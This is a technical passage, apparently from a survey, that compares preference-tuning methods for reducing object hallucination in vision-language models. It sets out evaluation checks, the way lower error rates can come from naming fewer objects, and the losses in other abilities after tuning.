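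The method proposed there, SymMPO, matches each picture m with a similar one, m′, and obtains a correct answer for each, y and y′. It trains the model to prefer y to y′ given m, and y′ to y given m′. Each comparison uses a single picture, so Z cancels. Because each answer is preferred once and rejected once, any shift in T widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount, and only V can improve both. SymMPO also adds ordinary DPO, an anchor and a small penalty that keeps the two margins similar.

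Deng and colleagues make Z cancel in another way. Their method, IC-VCO, puts both pictures in one prompt and tells the model which one to answer from. They also tested how much the missing term matters by comparing two simpler losses. With generated pictures, the loss that swapped pictures scored 1.97 points lower than the loss that compared answers to the same picture. With edited pictures, it scored 0.56 points lower. The two losses also differ in what they compare, so the missing term may not explain the whole gap.

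### Training with a clearer view

Two methods from 2026 also show the model a better view of the evidence. Zou and colleagues noticed that models often attend to the right part of a picture and still answer wrongly. Enlarging that part raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, from 49.3% to 58.1%. They conclude that the model had found the evidence but relied on it too little. But enlargement also gives the encoder more pixels per letter, so accuracy may have risen simply because the text was more legible.

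Their method, OPPO, trains the model to give the same correct answer a higher probability as the evidence gets clearer. If s(v) = log(π(y⁺ | v, q) / π₀(y⁺ | v, q)), the image part of the loss is

L = −log σ(β₁ [s(enlarged) − s(original)]) − log σ(β₂ [s(original) − s(degraded)])

In *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own preference pairs. For one kind of pair, it writes the chosen answer from the picture plus an enlarged crop of the region it attended to, and the rejected answer from the picture with that region partly erased. For the other kind, it writes the chosen answer from the clean picture and the rejected one from a noisy copy. An additional loss rewards the model when the chosen answer is more probable with the enlarged crop than with the region partly erased.

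LLaVA-1.5-7B named a wrong object in 26.7% of its AMBER descriptions after P2-DPO, compared with 34.5% after ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs. Both used the same prompts but different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. In the ablation, removing P2-DPO's additional loss raised the rate from 29.3% to 33.1%. The complete method's error rate was 2.6 points higher in the ablation than in the main comparison, which suggests that small differences are unreliable.

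### Gains over plain DPO on the same data

The fairest comparisons use the same training data for plain DPO and the newer method. The Object HalBench figures in the table show the share of descriptions that include a wrong object, so lower is better. For the other measures, higher is better.

| Method | Base model | Measure | Base | Plain DPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
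| SymMPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.5% |
| SymMPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER yes/no accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| Re-Align | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, adversarial | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Re-Align | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | POPE, adversarial | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| IC-VCO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Average of five tests | 62.5 | 66.1 | 66.8 |

How much comparing pictures helps seems to depend on the preference pairs. On Silkie's pairs, mDPO clearly beat plain DPO. On SymMPO's data, plain DPO produced the fewest wrong objects, and mDPO (19.9%) did no better than SymMPO. To make SymMPO's pairs, another model rewrote the tuned model's own answers around claims that matched or contradicted a detailed caption. Perhaps the model already learned most of what it needed for descriptions from the contrast between those answers.

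The SymMPO paper instead attributes this result to captions that contained too little fine detail. But all three methods were trained on answers built from such captions, so this doesn't by itself explain why plain DPO did best. On yes/no questions, mDPO and SymMPO both did much better than plain DPO.

Some of the improvement comes from the anchor, which doesn't compare images. SymMPO reached 81.7% on AMBER's yes/no questions without its symmetric comparison and 79.5% without the anchor. When Deng and colleagues tested IC-VCO on another model, removing the anchor lowered the average from 63.4 to 61.2, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. In the mDPO ablation, however, the image term mattered more than the anchor.

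Better pairs can also help plain DPO. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, switching from generated to edited pictures, with matching answers, raised plain DPO's average score by 1.1 points, and IC-VCO added another 0.7. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, the switch raised plain DPO's average by only 0.1 points, and IC-VCO scored 3 points higher. But IC-VCO lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on AMBER's relation questions, which was 76.0% before tuning, 81.0% after plain DPO on the edited data and 74.0% after IC-VCO. Only 828 of the 19,453 edited examples changed a relation.

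PEA-DPO has the most striking result, cutting LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate from 53.6% to 4.3%. But on MMHal-Bench, the stronger of its two loss terms alone cut the share of flawed answers from 54% to 38%, and the full method cut it to 36%. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, Zou and colleagues report an AMBER rate of 21.1% before tuning, 20.5% after DPO, 20.8% after mDPO and 19.2% after OPPO. The differences are so small that the choice of loss hardly matters for that model.

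### Objects that the scene or the question suggests

A more direct test uses pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues compared several tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on MOH, a set of pictures in which software has covered an expected object, such as a kitchen sink. The table shows how often each version's output described the covered object as present.

| Version | Direct question | Free description |
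|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% |
| Re-Align | 49.9% | 49.0% |
| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% |

Comparing pictures during training hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to direct questions. It helped the 13-billion-parameter version more. mDPO lowered the rate from 69.5% to 45.6%, and Re-Align lowered it to 39.4%. HII-DPO's lead is partly due to training on pictures altered in the same way.

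A question can also assume something that the picture contradicts, as in the earlier example of a baseball cap that isn't there. Khayatan and colleagues built the HalluScope test from such questions. InternVL3.5-8B correctly denied the presence of 94.1% of absent objects unrelated to the scene, but rejected only 41.6% of false assumptions about absent objects that would be plausible in it.

The tuning method HalluVL-DPO uses pairs in which the chosen answer follows the picture and the rejected one accepts a false assumption in the question. It gives more weight to pairs it estimates to be more informative. The researchers report a substantial reduction in this type of hallucination, with equal or better results on other hallucination tests and on visual ability. Because the method compares answers, a model could still learn to reject assumptions without using the image. One could test for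 this by asking which logo is on the batter's cap in two photographs, one with a cap and one without.

### Three checks for an evaluator

The first check is to repeat the training without images, using the same pairs and settings, then test both versions with images. If the version trained without images shows the same gain over the base model, the images used in training added no measurable benefit. This check requires one extra training run. The test should be larger than MMHal-Bench so that it can detect a small gain.

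The second check is to swap the image at test time. The evaluator asks the same question about two pictures that need different answers, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. A model that ignores the picture and gives the same answer both times scores zero, although it might get half of the individual questions right.

Another test is to add noise to the picture. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a moderate noise level, LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned with P2-DPO scored more than 4 points higher on POPE than the untuned model. Noise wouldn't affect a model that ignored pictures, so a stable score must also be high to be good evidence that the model uses the image.

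The third is to measure how far the answer's probability depends on the picture. For an answer y of n tokens, this is

D = (1/n) [log π(y | m, q) − log π(y | m⁻, q)]

The evaluator should compute D on new pictures before and after tuning, for both a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer. D should rise only for the correct answer. The evaluator should also report the answer's probability with the right picture, because D can rise even when that probability falls, if the probability with the wrong picture falls further. The pictures should be altered differently than in training, since a model trained on masked pictures may have learned to react to the mask.

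Attention maps are a weaker test of whether the model uses the image. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to the part of the picture containing the answer than to the rest. Ordinary DPO raised this ratio from 14.7 to 15.6, but accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.7% on questions where the model was already attending to the right part.

Few papers report these checks, even among those concerned with image use, and none of the nine compared here clearly reports all three. Only Wang and colleagues clearly report training without images. Yang and colleagues test models on pictures with an object removed, and Feng and colleagues measure how probability margins between pictures change with training. Nine papers are too few to estimate how often the whole field reports these checks, but the rate is probably lower in papers that don't focus on image use.

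## Testing whether the tuned model only says less

As the CHAIR example showed, a model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects. Stopping early lowers the rate because wrong objects tend to come late in a description. Suppose a model describes the bakery photograph by naming a woman, a bicycle, some loaves, a bench and a dog, in that order, and the last two aren't there. Stopping after the bicycle would cut its error rate from 40% to zero, but the description would also leave out the loaves.

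Published results often leave out the figures needed to check whether a tuned model only says less. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) lists results for eight fine-tuned LLaVA models but gives no recall figure on COCO photographs for six of them. In November 2026, Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, all tuned on automatically made preference pairs, by having each describe the same 500 COCO photographs in detail.

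| Version | CHAIRi | Distinct objects that are wrong | Recall | Object types per description | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.39% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 83.5 |

All four versions made fewer errors and named fewer objects. RLAIF-V named about 0.7 fewer wrong object types per description than the untuned model, but also about 0.4 fewer correct ones.

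### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee made the base model stop earlier to find out how much of the improvement it could match just by saying less. At each step, the model scores every possible next token and picks the one with the highest score. One of these tokens ends the text, and Lee added a constant b to its score. If the highest-scoring other token is 1.5 ahead of the end token before b is added, the model continues when b is 1 and stops when b is 2.

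Lee raised b until the base model's recall matched that of the tuned model, then compared their error rates. If H is the error rate, then

gain = H(base) − H(tuned)

remaining gain = H(base, stopped at the tuned model's recall) − H(tuned)

share reproduced by stopping = 1 − remaining gain / gain

For RLAIF-V, CHAIRi fell from 14.39% to 3.39%, an improvement of 11.00 points. When the base model stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi was about 7.65%. Stopping early therefore reproduces about 6.74 points, or 61%, of the improvement and leaves about 4.26 points unexplained.

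This check takes little compute because the constant b changes only where the text ends. Lee could generate each description once and work out where each positive value of b would have cut it off. This works only when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. To avoid fitting b to chance features of the test images, Lee chose it on one half of the photographs and compared the models on the other half, repeating this over several random splits.

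### How much of the gain remains

The table shows the results with 95% intervals in brackets. The second set consists of 500 other COCO photographs.

| Version | Gain in CHAIRi, points | Reproduced by stopping | Remaining gain, points | Remaining gain, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 61% (48 to 74) | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 4.99 (3.53 to 6.43) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 77% (63 to 90) | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 4.61 (3.10 to 6.11) |
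| CSR | 8.90 | 86% (72 to 100) | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | 164% (−432 to 897) | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | 1.09 (−0.39 to 3.06) |

On the second set, stopping reproduced 58% of the gain for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for both CSR and HA-DPO. HA-DPO's gain was too small to estimate this share reliably, as the very wide interval in the table shows.

CSR's remaining gain looks doubtful when measured by the share of descriptions that contain a wrong object. At equal recall, that share was 21.0% for CSR and 20.0% for the stopped base model. CSR mentioned objects 6.2 times per description and the stopped base model 4.3 times, so CSR's lower CHAIRi may come from repeating correct objects. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO did better than the stopped base model on both measures. For RLAIF-V, 14.8% of descriptions contained a wrong object, compared with 22.4% for the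 stopped model.

The result for RLAIF-V also depends on the test. On AMBER, its coverage fell by just 1.8 points, from 51.8% to 50.0%, so stopping the base model reproduced only 20% of the gain (6 to 37). Naming fewer objects therefore can't explain most of RLAIF-V's improvement. Stopping reproduced 64% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and just over 100% for CSR and HA-DPO, so in those last two cases the stopped base model did at least as well as the tuned one.

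Another way to account for coverage is object F1, which combines recall with the share of distinct named objects that are really there. No tuned version improved significantly on this measure:

- RLAIF-V changed by +1.8 points (−0.01 to 4.0).
- HA-DPO changed by +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.9).
- CHAIR-DPO changed by −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.8).
- CSR changed by −1.2 (−3.1 to 0.9).

On the second set, CSR's F1 fell by 2.0 points (−3.9 to −0.2), and RLAIF-V's rose by only 0.5 points. These intervals don't rule out a small real gain by RLAIF-V. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, although many users would mind an invented object more than a missing one. Comparing error rates at equal recall avoids having to choose a weight.

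### Why matching length is not enough

An older way to make a fair comparison is to match the length of the descriptions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, asked 12 models to describe 256 COCO photographs using 25 different prompts. For each model, CHAIRi rose roughly in a straight line with the average number of words, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99. Their method, LeHaCE, fits that line:

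CHAIRi at length ℓ = α + βℓ

The evaluator can then compare models at any chosen length, and the slope β shows how quickly errors build up as descriptions get longer.

| Model | CHAIRi at 20 words | CHAIRi at 80 words | Rise per extra word, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.35% | 10.61% | 0.14 |
| LLaVA | 7.22% | 10.46% | 0.05 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.30% | 7.07% | 0.05 |

These figures help separate the effect of length from that of the training data, which the earlier comparison of LLaVA's long captions with InstructBLIP's short ones couldn't do. At 20 words, LLaVA still has about three times InstructBLIP's error rate. At 80 words, their rates are level. Length therefore explains much, but not all, of the original difference.

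LeHaCE needs several prompts, since the line it fits is often unstable with only three. It also has a weakness with tuned models, because a description can stay long while naming fewer objects. RLAIF-V wrote slightly more words than the base model but named about one fewer object type. When Lee stopped the base model at each tuned model's word count instead of at its recall, this reproduced none of RLAIF-V's CHAIRi gain and only 14% of CHAIR-DPO's, 22% of CSR's and 24% of HA-DPO's. The base model matched RLAIF-V's recall in about 52 words, compared with RLAIF-V's 93. Lee used a single prompt and did not run LeHaCE, but any comparison based only on length would have the same weakness.

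### Getting the missing objects back

If the tuned models had only learned to stop too soon, making them write more should bring back the missing objects. Lee tested this by lowering the end token's score by up to 10. With no more than 5% of descriptions reaching the 512-token limit, RLAIF-V recovered only 2% of its lost recall on COCO, CHAIR-DPO 9% and CSR 4%. Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions repeated a type of object the description had already named. For example, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a description that already mentioned the people and the cake. HA-DPO recovered 58% of its lost recall, but it had lost only 4.5 points.

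This doesn't prove that the models can't name the missing objects, because Lee always used the same prompt. Asking for a list of everything in the picture might work better than forcing the model to continue its answer.

The base model's description of the same photograph named nearly half of the object types that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed. Lee used this to restore some of them without further training:

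1. List the object types that the base model's description names and the tuned model's doesn't.
2. Look up how probable the base model considered each object's first token when it first named the object.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, add "There is also a … in the image" to the tuned model's description.

With thresholds chosen on the first set of photographs, restoration raised RLAIF-V's recall on the second set from 66.4% to 79.2%, close to the base model's 80.1%. But the share of distinct objects that were wrong also rose, from 8.4% to 21.6%, compared with 26.9% for the base model. That share reached 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8% for CSR, which eliminated nearly all of their advantage over the base model. Only 41% to 45% of the added objects were in the photograph.

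A stricter threshold, meant to recover about half of the lost recall, gave a better balance. With it, RLAIF-V's error rate was 5.4 points lower than the stopped base model's at the same recall, and CHAIR-DPO's was 4.4 points lower. Restoration is more useful for finding candidate objects than as a complete fix. A next step would be to check each candidate against the image before adding it.

### Whether the tuned models look more carefully

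Lee also tested whether tuning had made the models respond more to the photograph, by measuring the log-probability each tuned model assigned to every object word in the base model's descriptions. RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of wrong objects by 4.21 more than that of real ones. When Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, the difference shrank to 0.85, so most of the difference depended on the model having the right photograph.

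For CHAIR-DPO, the difference was 0.52 with either photograph. This suggests that it learned which words are often wrong, regardless of what the photograph shows. CSR and HA-DPO also had small differences that were no larger with the right photograph. The test covers only words that the base model wrote, but its results are consistent with the others, in which RLAIF-V kept the largest gain at equal recall.

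On yes/no questions, saying less means answering "no" more often. On POPE's random split, RLAIF-V's yes ratio fell from 40.6% to 33.5% and its accuracy from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee shifted the base model's preference between "yes" and "no" by a constant, chosen to match the yes ratio of each tuned model. The shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the tuned model's on every split, and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. Tuning therefore seems to have changed how readily the models say yes, with little effect on how well they recognise objects. Some of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong, which may exaggerate RLAIF-V's loss of accuracy.

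Lee found no significant change for any tuned version on MMStar, a 1,500-question multiple-choice test of general visual ability. This is only mildly reassuring, because the base model scored 32.9% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

The 61% for RLAIF-V is the share of its gain that a user could have had without tuning. It doesn't mean that caution caused 61% of the gain, because RLAIF-V doesn't stop early and lowered its error rate in some other way.

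Stopping the base model early is also a weaker baseline than asking it for a short description, which needs no training either. When Lee asked the base model to describe the image "briefly", its CHAIRi was 11.46% at a recall of 79.0%, compared with 13.15% when it was stopped at that recall. This difference, measured on COCO, could be due to chance, but the short prompt also beat stopping on AMBER, where the interval for the difference excluded zero. A tuned model that beats the stopped base model might therefore have a smaller lead over the base model with a well-chosen prompt.

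All of these results come from one base model, one main prompt and descriptions generated without random sampling. They cover only objects, so they don't show whether tuned models also say less about colours, positions or actions. They also don't show what happens with a newer base model, which may make fewer guesses near the end of its descriptions for tuning to remove.

### Training a model to stop earlier

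Some researchers have made early stopping the remedy. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argue that overly detailed training descriptions teach a model to keep writing after it has run out of things it can see. Ordinary instruction tuning lowers the probability of the end token wherever the target text continues, even if the model has nothing reliable left to add. They removed the end token from the calculation at those positions:

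p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over every token j except the end token

Here z is the model's score for a token. Training no longer discourages the model from stopping, but still teaches it to stop where the target text ends.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut CHAIRi from 15.4% to 11.3% and the average length from 101 words to 76, while recall fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. Of the 367 objects dropped from the descriptions, 263 (72%) had been wrong. The method balanced errors and recall better than cutting off the text or adding a length penalty. POPE scores hardly changed, as expected for one-word answers.

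Yue and colleagues call the drop in recall a "beneficial compromise", which is reasonable for LLaVA-1.5 but less so for the original LLaVA. Training the original model on detailed captions with the new loss lowered its recall from 64.8% to 57.1%, while CHAIRi fell only from 13.8% to 13.2%.

Preference tuning can also shorten answers without being designed to. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, the chosen answers were short COCO captions and the rejected ones were the model's own longer descriptions. Tuning on these pairs, combined with a penalty on poorly supported object words, lowered CHAIRi from 15.6% to 9.6%, but it also halved the length of the descriptions and reduced recall from 78% to 70%. With a limit of 64 tokens, the tuned model still produced fewer flawed descriptions than the base model (21.5% against 28.0%). But its descriptions averaged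 28 words and the base model's averaged 50, so even this comparison matched neither length nor coverage.

### Methods that change only how the model writes

Fazli and colleagues tested methods that change how the model picks each word without changing its weights. They call the resulting trade-off between errors and coverage "risk suppression". Only two of the methods, CAAC and CEI, preserved recall, and only on LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, they lowered it by 5 and 11 points, respectively.

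CEI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi to 9.5% at a recall of 68.6%. Lee's base model, when stopped early, reached about 7.7% at a similar recall. The two studies used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stopping earlier might have worked at least as well.

A method called AFTER was the one clear exception to the trade-off. On AMBER, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained errors from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%.

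Fazli and colleagues also tested all 18 combinations of method and model on MMStar. Accuracy on questions about fine visual detail fell in 14 combinations and rose by more than one point in only two. Each category has 250 questions, so most individual changes could be due to chance, but the overall results don't suggest that these methods improve visual perception.

Mañas and colleagues show that a lower error rate doesn't have to cost coverage. At each step, their method has LLaVA-1.5-7B write 30 candidate sentences and keeps the one with the highest score:

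score = w × accuracy reward + (1 − w) × coverage reward

A reward model trained on preference pairs estimates accuracy, and an object detector helps estimate coverage. The user sets w between 0 and 1.

| Setting | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.05% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 (accuracy only) | 4.53% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 81.6% |
| w = 0 (coverage only) | 24.20% | 85.2% |

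At w = 0.25, the error rate is about half that of ordinary LLaVA at the same recall, which early stopping can't achieve. The improvement comes partly from the reward model and the detector, so it doesn't mean that LLaVA itself recognizes what is in an image better. The method also requires far more computation. On AMBER, the same setting raised coverage from 49.3% to 63.8%, but it also raised the share of descriptions with an error from 31.8% to 37.7%.

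### Rewarding coverage during training

Preference tuning could aim for the same balance. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split descriptions into small claims and had other models check them. To avoid favouring very short answers, they rewarded the number of claims as well as the share that were correct. They report a 40.5% relative fall in hallucination on a version of MMHal-Bench, along with more detailed captions.

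Their study also suggests that people value coverage. Experienced annotators' ratings of 500 captions correlated at 0.66 with a score that combined accuracy and coverage, but at only 0.35 with RLAIF-V's scoring method. The two scores also used different models to check the claims, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

*BalCapRL* (2026) and *CCCaption* (2026) each use two rewards, one for the share of a caption's claims that are true and another for how many facts about the picture the caption covers.

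*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) argues that leaving objects out and inventing them have different causes, and that methods which reduce omissions often increase inventions. In tests for *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025), the only method that raised recall was one that adjusts attention to the picture. Human evaluators agreed that it covered more, but found it slightly less precise.

### When caution is what the user wants

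Saying less isn't always a fault. Mañas and colleagues point out that a visually impaired person may want very precise descriptions of their surroundings, while someone generating captions to train another model may accept more errors to get more detail.

Users who can't see the picture have good reason to worry about invented objects. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind users check descriptions by comparing several tools, using other senses or asking a sighted person. But in an experiment cited in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), blind participants using a food recogniser noticed only half of its mistakes. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants trusted AI less with medicine than with everyday tasks, and often blamed their own camera work when the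 model was wrong.

Caution therefore suits tasks where a false statement could do harm and the user can ask again, such as identifying a packet of tablets. It suits street descriptions less well, because a blind user can't tell that the model left out a bicycle on the pavement. It also suits searchable photo archives poorly, because if a description omits an object, a search for that object won't find the picture.

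The argument for caution doesn't apply to yes/no questions. If an image contains a chair, a model can leave it out of a description without saying anything false, but answering "no" when asked whether there is a chair is a false statement. A cautious model would say it isn't sure.

Even where caution is useful, preference tuning may be an awkward way to produce it. A developer can adjust an early-stopping constant or a prompt for each task, but when Lee tried to make three of the tuned models write more, they brought back few of the missing objects. For users who want short, safe descriptions, a fair test would compare the tuned model's errors with the base model's when both cover equally little.

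## Checking that other abilities survive

After preference tuning, a model may describe pictures more accurately but get worse at reading signs, solving problems or answering questions without a picture. This loss, called an alignment tax, can occur because all these tasks use the same weights and many preference datasets contain little except descriptions of photographs and questions about them.

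### What to test before and after tuning

| Ability | Example tests | Possible false alarm or false comfort |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about pictures | MMBench, SEED-Bench, GQA, MMStar | Right answers in a format the scorer can't read |
| Reading text in pictures | OCRBench, TextVQA | Extra words around the right text |
| Reasoning | MMMU (college-level questions) | Lucky guesses among the options |
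| Text-only tasks | MT-Bench, IFEval | Judges that favour long answers |
| Calibration | Confidence compared with accuracy | Good accuracy with too much confidence |

A model can seem to have lost an ability when it has only answered in the wrong format. When Nam and Jeong tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF on MMStar, it scored 20.1%, although guessing among four options would give about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many answers didn't name an option clearly. Evaluators should read a sample of the wrong answers before concluding that a model has lost an ability.

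A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence can be the probability it gives to the option it chooses. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 600 questions but right on 70% of them, and 50% confident on another 400 and right on half. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of two answers, so it could make a model overconfident without changing which option it picks.

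There is little evidence on whether this happens. Sun and colleagues say that LLaVA-RLHF encourages calibration, but none of their four main benchmarks measures it. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference tuning for a related problem. Models trained by imitation to decline questions often decline ones they could answer, so the method trains them on which questions to decline.

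### Telling a real change from noise

MMStar has 1,500 questions. For a model that gets a third of them right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1500) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points either way. For the difference between two independent scores of this size, the margin is √2 times as large, about 3.4 points.

In RLAIF-V's original tests, tuning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMStar score from 33.3% to 35.4%. That gain of 2.1 points, or about 32 questions, is within the margin. But both versions answered the same questions, which allows a more precise estimate. If b questions changed from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the margin for the difference is

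1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 91 and c = 59, the margin is 1.6 points, so the gain is probably real. With b = 166 and c = 134, the net gain is the same but the margin is 2.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Papers should report b and c as well as the two averages.

Scores also vary with the test set-up. Untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 30.3% on MMStar in the tests by Feng and colleagues, 32.9% in Lee's, 33.3% in RLAIF-V's and 33.4% in Nam and Jeong's. This range is wider than RLAIF-V's gain, so a tuned model should be compared with a baseline from the same test run.

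### Small gains and losses

The table shows some published scores before and after preference tuning. All are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | Base model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | MMBench | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | POPE (F1) | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | MMBench | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| RLAIF-V | OmniLMM-12B | MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 |
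| PEA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| PEA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMMU, test set | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| ViPSy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMStar | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| ViPSy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | CV-Bench | 61.9 | 64.4 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning slightly harms small models but not larger ones. At 13 billion parameters, LLaVA-RLHF improved in all six MMBench categories. At 7 billion, it lost 4.1 points in logical reasoning and gained 4.1 on questions that compare objects. With all 2,974 MMBench questions, the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores would be about 2.5 points. They used only the development set, which makes the margin larger, so the overall change in either model could be noise. The larger model also used a higher image resolution, 336 by 336 pixels instead of 256 by 256, so size was not the only difference.

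The MMMU score fell 1.9 points after PEA-DPO. Feng and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the base model's, but the fall is probably real because the test set has about 10,500 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The 2.5-point gain on MMStar is less certain because that test is much smaller.

A single general benchmark can also miss a large loss. When Nam and Jeong retested the public RLAIF-V model, it scored 0.6 points higher than the base model on MMStar, and Lee found no significant change on that test either. But on CV-Bench, which tests counting, position and depth, RLAIF-V scored 42.4% and the base model 61.9%, a difference far too large to be chance. Nam and Jeong don't explain the drop, and unreadable answers could be part of the cause. HA-DPO and OPA-DPO lost at most 2.4 points on CV-Bench in the same tests, so such a large loss is not typical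 of preference tuning.

Nam and Jeong's own method, ViPSy, improved all three of their general tests. The reported 31.3% gain on MMVP is relative. The score rose from 23.3% to 30.6%, which is only 11 more correct out of 150 pairs of similar-looking pictures. The results on newer models are more reassuring. The average over the three tests rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points for each of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mPLUG-Owl3-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B.

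There are fewer results on reading text in images. Besides the OCRBench gain from the MM-RLHF data, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (2025) reports that mixed preference optimization improved InternVL2's score on the same test.

### Overfitting to easy pairs

*DA-DPO* reports much larger drops in accuracy after plain DPO on BPO, a set of 180,000 automatically made pairs. BPO's makers produced the rejected answers by weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. The table shows percent accuracy on GQA, which requires open-ended answers, and SEED-Bench, which is multiple-choice.

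| Base model | Test | Base | Plain DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| | SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | GQA | 63.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| | SEED-Bench | 67.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | GQA | 59.6 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| | SEED-Bench | 75.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 |

The researchers blame easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. A model can keep widening the margin on such pairs without learning to notice finer errors. Their remedy, DA-DPO, estimates how easy each pair is without training another model:

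1. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the picture, and LLaVA-1.5-7B computes how probable each answer is.
2. For each scorer, the method subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's. A large difference means an easy pair.
3. It converts both differences to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, with more weight on the scorer that more often favours the chosen answer.

If e is the result and M is the ordinary DPO margin, the new loss is

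L = −E log σ((1 + e) · M)

This is the same as using a larger β, the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the base model, on easy pairs. A pair's influence on the model is proportional to (1 + e) · σ(−(1 + e) · M). At the start, when M is 0, the easiest pair (e = 1) has twice as much influence as the hardest (e = 0). When M is 3 for both, the easiest pair has only about a tenth as much influence as the hardest. The model therefore still learns from easy pairs, but stops learning from them sooner.

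The 7B comparison in the table exaggerates the benefit. Its plain-DPO scores come from a model that BPO's makers released, trained with β = 0.1, while DA-DPO used 0.2. If e averages about 0.5, a fairer match is plain DPO with β = 0.3, which scored 56.8% on GQA and 54.7% on SEED-Bench. DA-DPO still scores higher, at 59.8% and 64.8%, but its lead on GQA shrinks from 14.5 points to 3.

DA-DPO also reduced hallucination more than plain DPO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER descriptions with a wrong object was 36.4% before tuning, 35.7% after plain DPO and 28.0% after DA-DPO.

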